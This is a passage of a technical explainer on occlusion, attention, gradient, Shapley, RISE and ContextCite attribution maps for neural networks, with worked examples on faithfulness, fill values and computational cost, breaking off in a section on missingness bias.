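# Occlusion Maps and Attention Maps as Explanations of Vision and Sequence Models

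## Two ways to ask what a model used

Researchers use occlusion maps and attention maps to explain why a neural network produced a particular output. To make an occlusion map, a researcher hides one part of the input at a time, runs the network again, and records how much the output changes. An attention map shows the weights that the network computes and uses to mix information from different parts of the input. Either one usually appears as a heat map laid over a photograph or a sentence, with warm colours on the high-scoring parts. Although the two maps come from quite different operations, people tend to read both as showing what the model relied on.

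### What the models compute

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and produces a score, also called a logit, for each class it has learned to tell apart. A score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "horse" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

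Anyone who measures how an output changes has to choose between scores and probabilities. Suppose that hiding part of the photograph leaves the dog score at 2 but raises the cat score from 1 to 3, so the probability of "dog" drops to about 0.26. A map built on probabilities would mark the hidden part as important for "dog", while a map built on scores would leave it blank. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of explanation methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) take the score before softmax as the quantity to explain. *Explainable Breast Cancer Detection Using Hierarchical Multi-Scale and Edge-Aware Transformer Networks* instead records the drop in the model's certainty.

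Most experiments on these maps use one of three network designs. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters across an image, layer after layer, and each filter responds to a local pattern. This produces feature maps, grids in which a vector of numbers describes each region of the image. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a vector that summarizes the elements so far. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, processes all the elements together. Each layer updates every element's vector with a weighted average of information from the elements around it, using weights called attention weights. A small network then processes each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

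A transformer processes elements called tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word. A vision transformer cuts an image into a grid of small squares, called image patches, and turns each one into a vector. It also adds a classification token that corresponds to no part of the image. The prediction comes from that token (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026, *In Transformer We Trust?*). A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it scores each one as a candidate for the next token. A vision-language model does the same, but its input includes image tokens as well as text tokens. For both kinds of model, "the output" often means the score of a single generated token, in which case explaining a full answer takes many maps.

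### Attribution maps, and whether to believe them

An attribution map scores how much each part of one input mattered to one output of the model. In Sarpong and Commey's notation, for a model *f* and an input *x* with *d* features (pixels, regions, words or tokens), the map is a vector φ(*f*, *x*) of *d* numbers that divide the credit or blame for the prediction among the features. The map applies only to that input and output, such as one photograph and one class.

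"Mattered" can mean several things here. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, since each must define, for example, what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the prediction with. Different choices give different maps. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both methods put the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders were unrelated.

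Choosing whichever of several maps looks most sensible confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of the first without the second. In a photograph of a dog, a heat map for the class "Siberian husky" highlights the dog, as one would expect. But the map for "transverse flute" on the same photograph looks essentially the same, so the first map cannot explain why the model chose husky over flute. This single example doesn't show how often such maps occur. Rudin points out, however, that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, so readers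 would not notice the similarity.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measured how much a model's attribution maps can improve without a similar improvement in its behaviour. The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut in the training images. In one version, the shortcut was a coloured square in the upper-left corner that matched the class up to 95% of the time. They then trained classifiers with an extra objective that pushed the attribution map onto the garment. This raised the share of attribution that fell on the garment by as much as 14 percentage points on average, but average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the garment raised accuracy more, by up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less.

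In one case, where the coloured square was most predictive of the class, Dembinsky and colleagues found that a combination of objectives made a CNN depend more on the garment and improved its accuracy once the square no longer went with the class. The maps also moved onto the garment, but they did worse than before when tested by altering the regions they ranked highest. The researchers interpret this to mean that the maps had shifted towards the garment more than the model had. They also note the reverse possibility, that an ordinary model's maps can look wrong but score as highly faithful because they highlight the square, which the model does use.

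An attribution map can highlight a shortcut that the model never learned. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five attribution methods on images with a translucent watermark, and all five highlighted the mark, even for models whose training images had never contained one. Those models could not have learned to associate the watermark with a class, though a person looking at the maps would naturally conclude that they had.

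Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, since a person who could tell whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the map. The same objection applies to testing a map by its agreement with human annotations. Because explanations simplify, they will differ from what the model does on some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input rather than require perfect faithfulness.

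Rudin draws a harsher conclusion from the same observation. She argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which tenth, no single one deserves trust, and high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can find out where a method is reliable. Jacovi and Goldberg respond to Rudin's proposal by arguing that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, which some researchers had taken to be interpretable by design before experiments cast doubt on that view.

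### Changing the input, or reading the weights

Occlusion is an intervention, in which somebody changes the input and watches the output, whereas attention is a readout of a quantity that the model computes anyway. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) makes the same distinction. According to the paper, visualisation observes existing patterns and is useful for forming hypotheses, but establishing which patterns drive behaviour requires an experiment that manipulates the model.

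If a classifier rates the sentence "The film was not good" as negative, and deleting "not" flips the rating to positive, then the model's output on this sentence depended on that word. A researcher could instead look at the model's attention weights and find a weight of 0.4 on "not". This means that one weighted average inside the model gave 40% of its weight to the vector at that position. The weight doesn't show what that vector contained by then, or what later layers did with the result.

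The intervention also has a limit that is easy to miss in medicine. Hiding a shadow on a chest X-ray shows how the model responds to the shadow's absence, but not how the shadow relates to the disease. Sarpong and Commey call replacing features with reference values a "hard intervention", but they warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world. That reading would require assumptions about how the data arose, and papers rarely state them.

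*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, sets a demanding standard for either kind of map to count as an explanation of a decision. The map should highlight every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

An occlusion map measures how much the output changes when part of the input is hidden, but explaining that change requires two further assumptions. The first is that the output changed because the content was missing. A grey square in the middle of a photograph also makes the photograph unlike anything in the training data, which could itself change the output. The second is that effects measured one at a time add up to a picture of the whole. If a review calls a film both "dreadful" and "awful", deleting either word may leave the model's verdict unchanged, so both words would score near zero even though the verdict depends on them.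 Jacovi and Goldberg list this second assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently of each other, among those behind heat maps in general, without endorsing it.

An attention map needs an extra step, because someone must first connect the weights to the output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives some reason to expect a connection. It argues that the weight on an image region controls how much signal from that region can enter the representation of the next text token, so removing a heavily weighted region should tend to have a larger effect. The paper offers this as intuition, and the argument covers only one route through the network. Jain and Wallace proposed stricter conditions in 2019, which Mondal and Jagtap summarise. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, and they should be exclusive, meaning that a very different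 set of weights should not lead to the same prediction. Researchers have argued ever since about whether attention meets these conditions and whether they are the right ones.

Much of that argument depends on interventions. Jacovi and Goldberg treat any heat map, including an attention map, as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more, which can be tested by erasing parts of the input. Erasing the highest-ranked parts should change the model's decision, while erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not.

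Passing would still leave much unexplained. As Rudin puts it, knowing where a network is looking does not tell anyone what it is doing with that part of the image. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* makes a similar criticism of both attribution and attention maps, and recommends methods that answer other questions, such as what smallest change to an image would reverse the diagnosis.

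### Gradient-based importance

Many experiments compare attention and occlusion with a third measure, the gradient. For a class score $f_c$ and an input feature $x_i$, the gradient $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, whereas occlusion needs a new run for every hidden region. But the effect of a tiny change can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. For example, if a score rises with a pixel's brightness until both reach 1 and then stays level, the gradient at brightness 2 is zero, even though blacking out the pixel would take the score from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. Integrated Gradients avoids it by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. In the example,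 the average slope along the path is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the pixel is credited with its full effect of 1. Grad-CAM, the most common method in medical imaging, takes the gradient with respect to the feature maps of a chosen convolutional layer and combines those maps into one coarse heat map. It evaluates the gradient at a single point, so saturation can still affect it, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, points out.

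### Origins and present use

Occlusion maps date from 2013 and 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a grey square across photographs and recorded how a CNN's output changed. Attention was first used to improve models' performance. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, trace its modern form to Bahdanau and colleagues, who added it to a recurrent translation model in 2014 to address structural problems in such networks. Researchers applied it to image captioning in 2015. In a captioning model, a CNN turns the image into vectors for its regions, and an RNN writes the caption word by word, using its hidden state at each step to weight the regions. These weights provide a heat map for each word without extra computation. Brauwers and Frasincar take each weight as a direct indication of its vector's importance, an interpretation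 Jain and Wallace had already challenged.

Both kinds of map are still in use, but reviews that count them find attention maps far more often than occlusion maps. Mondal and Jagtap report that attention weights are still widely used for debugging and analysing models, despite the dispute. The counts come mostly from medical imaging. Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, reviewed 61 studies published since 2022. Grad-CAM appeared in 36 of them and attention maps in 9. Two more used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers, and two used occlusion. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covered 127 studies of oral-cancer photographs and found that 47 used any explanation method, including 31 that used Grad-CAM and 5 that used attention maps.

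Some researchers use occlusion and attention together. *A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* uses occlusion analysis, attention maps and a Grad-CAM variant, so that its case for clinical plausibility rests on more than one method. For text, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compares token occlusion with gradients and with the product of attention and gradient.

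Of the 61 dental studies that Al-Hammad and colleagues reviewed, 56 checked in some way whether the highlighted regions made anatomical sense, but none tested whether the maps were faithful.

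## Computing an occlusion map, with one occluder and with many masks

Anyone who can run a model on inputs of their choice can compute an occlusion map for it. The method needs no access to the weights, so it works in the same way on a CNN, a transformer or a commercial system that returns only a probability. For an image classifier, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the output for the class of interest, say 0.90 for "dog".
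2. Place the occluder, usually a square, in the top-left corner. Replace the pixels under it with a fill value such as grey, and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new output from the original one. If the model now gives "dog" 0.60, the score for this position is 0.30.
4. Move the occluder along by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has covered the whole image.
5. Give each pixel the average score of all the positions at which the occluder covered it, and draw the averages as a heat map.

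In symbols, let $x^{(p)}$ be the input with region $p$ replaced, and let $T_i$ be the set of occluder positions that cover pixel $i$. Then

$$R_p = f(x) - f(x^{(p)}), \qquad \phi_i = \frac{1}{|T_i|}\sum_{p \in T_i} R_p .$$

*Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) uses this averaged version to explain a CNN that recognises voltage disturbances in a power grid. The input is a waveform of 640 samples, so the occluder is a window that slides along the time axis.

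A negative score means that hiding the region raised the output, so the region counted against the class. Researchers often discard the sign before anyone looks at the map, which makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it. Chen and colleagues take absolute values before evaluating their maps, as do Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers. Both papers also rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so a map whose largest drop is 0.01 can look as vivid as one whose largest drop is 0.9.

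The choice between probabilities and raw scores matters most when the model is very confident. Suppose there are two classes and the score for "dog" leads by 10, which gives a probability of 0.99995. If hiding the dog's face halves the lead to 5, the probability falls only to 0.993. A map of scores would show a large effect, while a map of probabilities would be almost blank. Probabilities have the advantage of a fixed scale. No drop can exceed 1, and Chen and colleagues use that bound to prove that their averages over many maps converge.

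### Occluder size, stride and cost

The size of the occluder limits how precisely the map can locate anything. Suppose a classifier depends on a single pixel and the occluder is 32 pixels wide. Every position that covers the pixel produces the same drop, so the map shows a blob that reaches up to 31 pixels in each direction and fades towards its edges. A shorter stride makes the blob smoother but no narrower.

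Chen and colleagues used a window of 64 samples, which is one cycle of the 50-hertz supply at their sampling rate, but some of the disturbances in their data are much shorter. Only about 3% of the ordinary occlusion map's total fell on the disturbance itself for spikes, and less than 1% for impulsive transients. These figures are low partly because the window is so wide. Even if a classifier depended on only one sample, a 64-sample window would put just 1/64 of the map's total, or 1.6%, on that sample.

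A smaller occluder doesn't always help. Chen and colleagues tried windows of 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples and measured how well the highest-scoring samples overlapped with the true disturbance, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlaps were 0.63, 0.67, 0.72 and 0.71. Their maps combined 100 slightly different versions of the network, so plain occlusion might give somewhat different numbers. They argue that a window shorter than one cycle leaves part of the repeating pattern in place, and the response then mixes the loss of evidence with the effect of cutting a wave at an odd point. Similarly, in a photograph, an occluder four pixels wide may remove too little of a dog's face to affect the output at any position, even if the model depends on the face.

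The size and stride also determine how many times the model must run. An occluder of width $w$ with stride $s$ has $\lfloor (W-w)/s \rfloor + 1$ positions along one side of an image of width $W$. For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel occluder and a stride of 8, there are 25 positions in each direction, which requires 625 runs, plus one on the original image. A pixel away from the border lies under 16 of those 625 positions. With a stride of 32, the squares no longer overlap and 49 runs are enough, but the map is a coarse grid. A stride of 4 requires 2,401 runs and a stride of 1 requires 37,249. The runs are independent, so a researcher with enough hardware can do many of them at once.

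In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, occlusion was the slowest of the 13 methods, averaging 11.0 seconds per image compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM. The paper does not give the occluder size or the stride, although the formula shows that the time depends strongly on both.

Checking whether a map is peculiar to one trained network multiplies the number of runs. Chen and colleagues need 74 runs for one waveform, and they repeat the procedure for 100 versions of the network with slightly different weights, which makes 7,400 runs. In one of their examples, three versions with similar accuracy all correctly classified a waveform as a combination of flicker and a sag (a temporary dip in voltage), but their occlusion maps differed on whether the flicker, the sag or both had driven the answer. Each map may still be accurate for its own network, but it is weak evidence about another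 network trained for the same job, even if the two make the same predictions.

### The object or its surroundings

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), used occlusion to test whether an image classifier identifies the object or relies on its surroundings. A network might label a boat correctly because of the water around it, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs would not reveal this. Their model was an eight-layer CNN trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labelled classes. They moved a grey square across three test photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. Because they plotted the probability rather than the drop in it, the important regions in their figure are the blue ones, where the probability is low.

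The first photograph shows a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the network's most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car labeled "car wheel", the probability of that label fell most when the square covered the wheel. In a photograph of an Afghan hound with people, the probability of the dog's label fell most when the square covered the dog.

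At each position of the square, Zeiler and Fergus also recorded the total activity of one feature map in the last convolutional layer, the one that had responded most strongly to the original photograph. They did this to check another technique in the paper, which projects a feature map's activity back onto the pixels to display the pattern that activated it. Covering the displayed pattern greatly reduced the activity, so the displays appeared accurate.

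In two of the three photographs, however, the strongest feature map and the classifier were sensitive to different things. In one, the feature map responded to the writing on a car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, the feature map responded to people's faces, while the classifier was most sensitive to the hound. Zeiler and Fergus explain the second result by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps. Someone who looked only at where the network was most active would have been wrong about what the classification depended on most in both photographs.

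The paper says that the photographs "clearly show" the model localising the objects. Its closing discussion makes the weaker claim that the model is highly sensitive to local structure and is "not just using broad scene context". The evidence fits this weaker claim better. In these photographs, the correct label depended heavily on the object, and the surroundings alone were not enough to sustain it. But three examples cannot show how often this is true across 1,000 classes, some of which may be tied to a typical background much more closely than dogs are.

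The method also detects reliance on objects more easily than reliance on backgrounds. A square that hides a dog's whole face hides only a small part of the lawn, so if the model used the grass, the remaining grass could still provide enough evidence to keep the map flat there. To test for reliance on context, a researcher would also have to hide the entire background or move the dog to a different one. The tennis ball makes the map harder to interpret too, because part of the fall in "Pomeranian" may have come from "tennis ball" taking a larger share of the probability once the face was hidden.

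### Words, DNA letters and retrieved sentences

Text already comes in units, so a researcher can remove one word at a time instead of sliding a window. The change in the output is that word's leave-one-out score. Scoring a 20-word sentence takes 21 runs, including one on the full sentence. In 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky generalised this method and called it representation erasure. They erased whole words, single dimensions of the word vectors and single hidden units, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct label fell. This measures the importance of parts of the network's internal representation as well as of words.

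For models that take DNA sequences as input, the usual version replaces a letter instead of deleting it. Researchers call this in silico mutagenesis, because it imitates a laboratory mutation on a computer. They substitute each of the three other letters at every position, so a sequence of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 runs. The three scores for a position can differ in informative ways. For example, changing a G to an A might abolish the predicted binding of a protein, while changing it to a C might have no effect. Every altered input keeps its length and uses the same four letters, so it is less unusual as an input than a photograph with a grey square in it, although the particular sequence may never occur in nature.

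*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify which sentences in the documents supplied with a question led a language model to make a given statement in its answer. It measures the probability of the statement, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. One map can therefore explain a phrase, a sentence or the whole answer, without a separate map for every token.

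Their leave-one-out score for a sentence is the log-probability of the statement given the full documents minus its log-probability with that sentence removed. A score of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, means that removing the sentence halved the statement's probability.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish leave-one-out scores from the citations that chatbots usually offer, which point to a passage that supports the statement. If the model misreads a sentence and produces a false statement, nothing in the documents supports the statement, but the leave-one-out score can still identify the sentence that it misread. If the model ignored the documents and answered from what it learned in training, every sentence should score near zero.

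### Redundant evidence and joint evidence

All the scores can also be near zero when the model did use the documents. If two sentences state the same fact, occluding one can have little effect because the other is still there, as with "dreadful" and "awful" in the film review.

The opposite problem arises when the model needs two pieces of evidence together. For example, a classifier might output 1 for "zebra" only if it detects both stripes and the shape of a horse, and 0 otherwise. Hiding either one takes the output from 1 to 0, so each scores 1. The scores add up to 2, even though hiding both lowers the output by only 1.

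A standard remedy comes from game theory. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among players, treats the parts of the input as players who join one at a time. Each part receives the change in output at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With $d$ parts, and with $v(S)$ for the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present, the value of part $i$ is

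$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the full input and the output with everything hidden.

For two parts, A and B, there are only two orders. If either part is enough on its own, whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each receives 0.5. If both are necessary, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the second part is added, and each again averages 0.5. The table also includes a model in which A and B each contribute 0.5 in either order. In every row, B has the same scores as A.

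| How the output depends on A and B | Drop when only A is hidden | Rise when only A is shown | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Occlusion, shown in the first column of numbers, misses both A and B when either is enough on its own. The Shapley value is nonzero for both parts in every case, but it is the same for three quite different models. With two parts, it is the average of the other two columns, and averaging removes the difference that distinguishes the models. A researcher who wants to know whether A and B are substitutes or are needed together does better to report both of those columns. For two parts, that takes only four runs, one for each combination of hidden and shown.

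An image divided into 49 squares has $2^{49}$ combinations of visible and hidden squares, more than 500 trillion, so its Shapley values have to be estimated from a sample of those combinations.

Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as "a single-coalition Shapley estimate", where a coalition is a set of parts that are present. The description is accurate in that occlusion measures a region's contribution to only one coalition, the one that contains everything else. That coalition has a weight of $1/d$ in the Shapley formula, so for an image with 49 squares, occlusion covers only 1/49 of the total weight in the average.

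They add that the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the region are independent of those inside it. If "independent" has its usual statistical meaning, the example above contradicts this. Suppose A and B each appear independently in half of all photographs, and either alone is enough for the model. In a photograph that contains both, occlusion still gives each a score of 0, while the Shapley value of each is still 0.5. The discrepancy comes from how the model combines the parts, so how often they occur together in the data doesn't affect the calculation.

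The two measures do agree if the model's output is a sum of one term that depends only on the hidden region and another that depends only on the rest, as in the last row of the table. The region then contributes the same amount to every coalition, so measuring its contribution to one is enough. Sarpong and Commey may have this in mind. Statistical independence matters for a different question in their survey, namely whether hidden features should be given values that fit the visible ones.

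### RISE: random masks for images

One way to find redundant evidence is to hide many parts at once, in random combinations, so that some runs lack both copies. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this for images. A random mask $M$ keeps some pixels and darkens the others to zero. The importance of a pixel is the model's average output over the masks that keep that pixel:

$$S(i) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_n)\,M_n(i).$$

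Here $\odot$ means multiplying the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and $N$ is the number of masks. To compute the expression on the right, the researcher multiplies each mask by the output it produced, adds the results and divides by a constant. Masks that left the dog visible produce high outputs and contribute more to the sum, so the pixels they have in common end up bright.

Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask from a small grid in which each cell is kept with a fixed probability. They do not switch individual pixels on and off at random because, they point out, such scattered changes can disturb a network's output out of proportion to what they hide, and the number of possible masks would be astronomical. For a 224-pixel image and a 7-by-7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide. They enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, with smooth transitions between cells, and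 crop it to the image's size at a random offset, so the cell boundaries fall in different places in different masks. The smooth transitions avoid sharp artificial edges but leave some pixels partly dimmed. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that one must ignore these intermediate values for the score to be exactly the average output with the pixel included.

The either/both example shows the benefit of using many masks. Let each mask keep A and B independently with probability 0.5. When either is enough, A and B each score 1, the average output over the masks that keep them. An irrelevant pixel scores 0.75, because the output is 1 in three of the four combinations of A and B. When both are necessary, A and B each score 0.5 and an irrelevant pixel scores 0.25. A and B therefore score higher than the background in both cases, whereas leave-one-out scores don't distinguish them from the background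 when either is enough. But the difference is 0.25 in both cases, so after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, the two models look identical, as they did with Shapley values.

The example also shows that zero has no special meaning in a RISE map. An irrelevant pixel receives the average output over all masks, which may be high, so only differences within the map are meaningful. Random sampling adds noise to those differences. If the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3, the mean of 2,000 of them has a standard error of about 0.007, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. Nishankar and colleagues say the method uses thousands of masks. That is more than the 625 runs in the earlier sliding-occluder calculation, so hiding many parts at once does not by itself reduce the computation needed for a map.

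Petsiuk and colleagues describe a photograph of sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used CNN, wrongly detected a cow. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep and the map for "cow" highlighted a black one. The network may have made this mistake because its training data contained few black sheep, but somebody would have to check this guess by counting them. In another photograph, the network gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%, and the map for "person" highlighted mainly the left-hand bird. Unlike the husky and flute maps in Rudin's example, these maps differ between classes, so they can help to explain why the network gave one label and not another.

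Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE matched or outperformed other methods, including some that use the network's gradients, on several standard image datasets. Their tests included deletion curves, which show how the output changes as the highest-scoring pixels are removed.

Eight years later, Nishankar and colleagues found more mixed results. RISE was the most stable method overall when they altered the input slightly. But its maps were very diffuse, and on seven of the eight networks its highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the object less often than plain occlusion's did. On ResNet-50, the rates were 82% for RISE, 95% for occlusion and 61% for a random point. This does not settle which method is better, because a map can be faithful and still highlight something outside the box. Nishankar and colleagues also don't report how many masks they used. RISE took only 0.67 seconds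 per image, a sixteenth of the time occlusion took, so using more masks might have given sharper maps.

### Searching for a mask

A researcher can also search for an informative mask instead of drawing masks at random. Sarpong and Commey describe a method by Fong and Vedaldi that looks for a small, smooth mask that reduces the output as much as possible. A later version fixes the mask's area in advance, so the researcher doesn't have to decide how heavily to penalize larger masks.

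When either A or B is enough to sustain the output, the smallest mask that lowers the output has to hide both, so both appear in the map. When both are necessary, hiding one is enough, and a search for the smallest mask will stop there. The map then omits the other part, although the model depends on it just as much. Which of the two appears may depend on their sizes or on where the search began.

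### ContextCite: random removals for text

Random removal also works for the documents given to a language model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues divide them into sentences and draw random subsets in which each sentence has an even chance of staying. For each subset they run the model and compute the probability $p$ of the original statement, without generating a new answer. They then fit a linear equation that predicts the result from which sentences were present:

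$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d ,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ was present and 0 if it was not. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side stretches the probability onto a scale with no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear equation better than a quantity confined between 0 and 1. It also avoids the problem of the very confident classifier, whose probability barely moves when its evidence weakens.

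Ordinary regression needs at least as many runs as there are weights to estimate. ContextCite can use fewer because it uses LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is reasonable if a statement depends on only a few sentences. To check this, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In a summarisation task and a question-answering task, the number of relevant sentences was usually small, even when the documents were long.

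In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs, whereas leave-one-out scores would have needed 98. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was nearly the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear equation described this case well.

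Random removal can detect two sentences that repeat the same fact, which leave-one-out cannot do. On average, both sentences are missing from about 8 runs out of 32, and the probability falls in those runs. With five copies of the fact, all of them would be missing from only one run in 32, so the method could easily overlook them.

The scores also measure something slightly different from leave-one-out scores. A random subset of 98 sentences usually contains between 40 and 60 of them, so ContextCite measures how much a sentence matters when about half of the others are missing, although the model wrote its answer with all of the text available. The two measures could differ considerably for a sentence that makes sense only together with an earlier one.

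Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the method on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require combining several documents, and summaries of news stories. They used Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. One test removes the highest-scoring sentences and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. If only one sentence is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out scores, which by definition identify the most damaging single removal. The other test removes random sets of sentences and checks whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences correctly rank the effects of those removals.

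They conclude from these tests that ContextCite is effective at finding the sentences responsible for an answer. Both tests remove sentences in the same way as the method does, so if a model reacts oddly to a text with gaps, the scores and the tests will share the error. Two practical uses of the scores therefore provide useful additional evidence. Keeping only the most relevant sentences and generating the answer again improved question answering on several benchmarks, and the scores consistently exposed text that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

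Like the Shapley value, the weights in the linear equation don't distinguish cases where either part is enough from cases where both are necessary. If the left-hand side is 1 or 0 according to the either/both rules and the LASSO penalty is left out, the regression gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each in both cases. But the equation fits badly. The true values are 1 with both parts present and 0 with both absent, while the equation predicts 1.25 and 0.25 when either is enough, and 0.75 and –0.25 when both are necessary. A researcher can detect such errors by setting aside some of the random removals and comparing the predictions with the results, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. Leave-one-out scores don't allow a comparable check, because none of the runs removes two parts together.

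## What replaces the hidden part

An occlusion map compares the original input with a copy in which something else fills the hidden region. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square, and Petsiuk and colleagues darkened pixels to zero. A CNN slides its filters over a complete grid of numbers, so every hidden pixel still needs a value. A grey square adds four straight edges and a flat interior, and a network may react to these as well as to the loss of what the square covers.

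### How the fill changes the ranking

The fill matters even for a model that never reacts oddly to squares. Take a greyscale picture with three regions of equal size, where 0 is black and 1 is white. One region has a uniform brightness of 0.9 and another a uniform brightness of 0.1. The third has stripes of 0.2 and 0.8, so its average is 0.5 and its contrast, the lightest value minus the darkest, is 0.6. The average of the whole picture is also 0.5. Suppose the model computes

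$$f = b_{\text{bright}} - 2\,b_{\text{dark}} + k_{\text{striped}},$$

where $b$ is a region's brightness and $k$ its contrast. The original picture scores 0.9 – 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.3. The table gives the drop in the score for each combination of region and fill. Blurring here means replacing a region with its own average.

| Fill value | Bright region | Dark region | Striped region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.9 | –0.2 | 0.6 |
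| Mean colour (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Blur | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Each fill ranks a different region as most important, and all nine numbers are correct. The top row measures the effect of turning a region black, the middle row the effect of turning it mid-grey, and the bottom row the effect of removing its detail. A region's importance is undefined here until someone chooses one of these comparisons.

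The blur row also shows that occlusion can miss a region the model relies on heavily. If the region already looks like its fill, hiding it doesn't change the input, so it scores zero.

Chen and colleagues had this problem with their voltage signals. During an interruption, the voltage falls almost to zero. They also used zero as the fill value, so hiding the interruption barely altered the waveform. On average, 34% of the ordinary occlusion map's total fell on the interruption, compared with 58% for sags. They attribute the lower share to the fill, which is plausible, but they didn't test another value to confirm it. Zero fill could also make the map overstate the importance of a healthy stretch of signal, because a cycle of zeros there looks like an interruption, which is one of the classes the network can choose.

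### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how strongly a network's predictions depend on the fill rather than the remaining picture. They used 10,000 ImageNet photographs to compare ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They divided each photograph into squares 16 pixels wide and removed more and more of them, painting the squares black for ResNet-50 and deleting the matching tokens for the transformer. The transformer needs no fill because it can process any number of tokens, and each remaining token still carries information about its original position.

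When squares of a flatworm photograph were blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. The transformer still predicted "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

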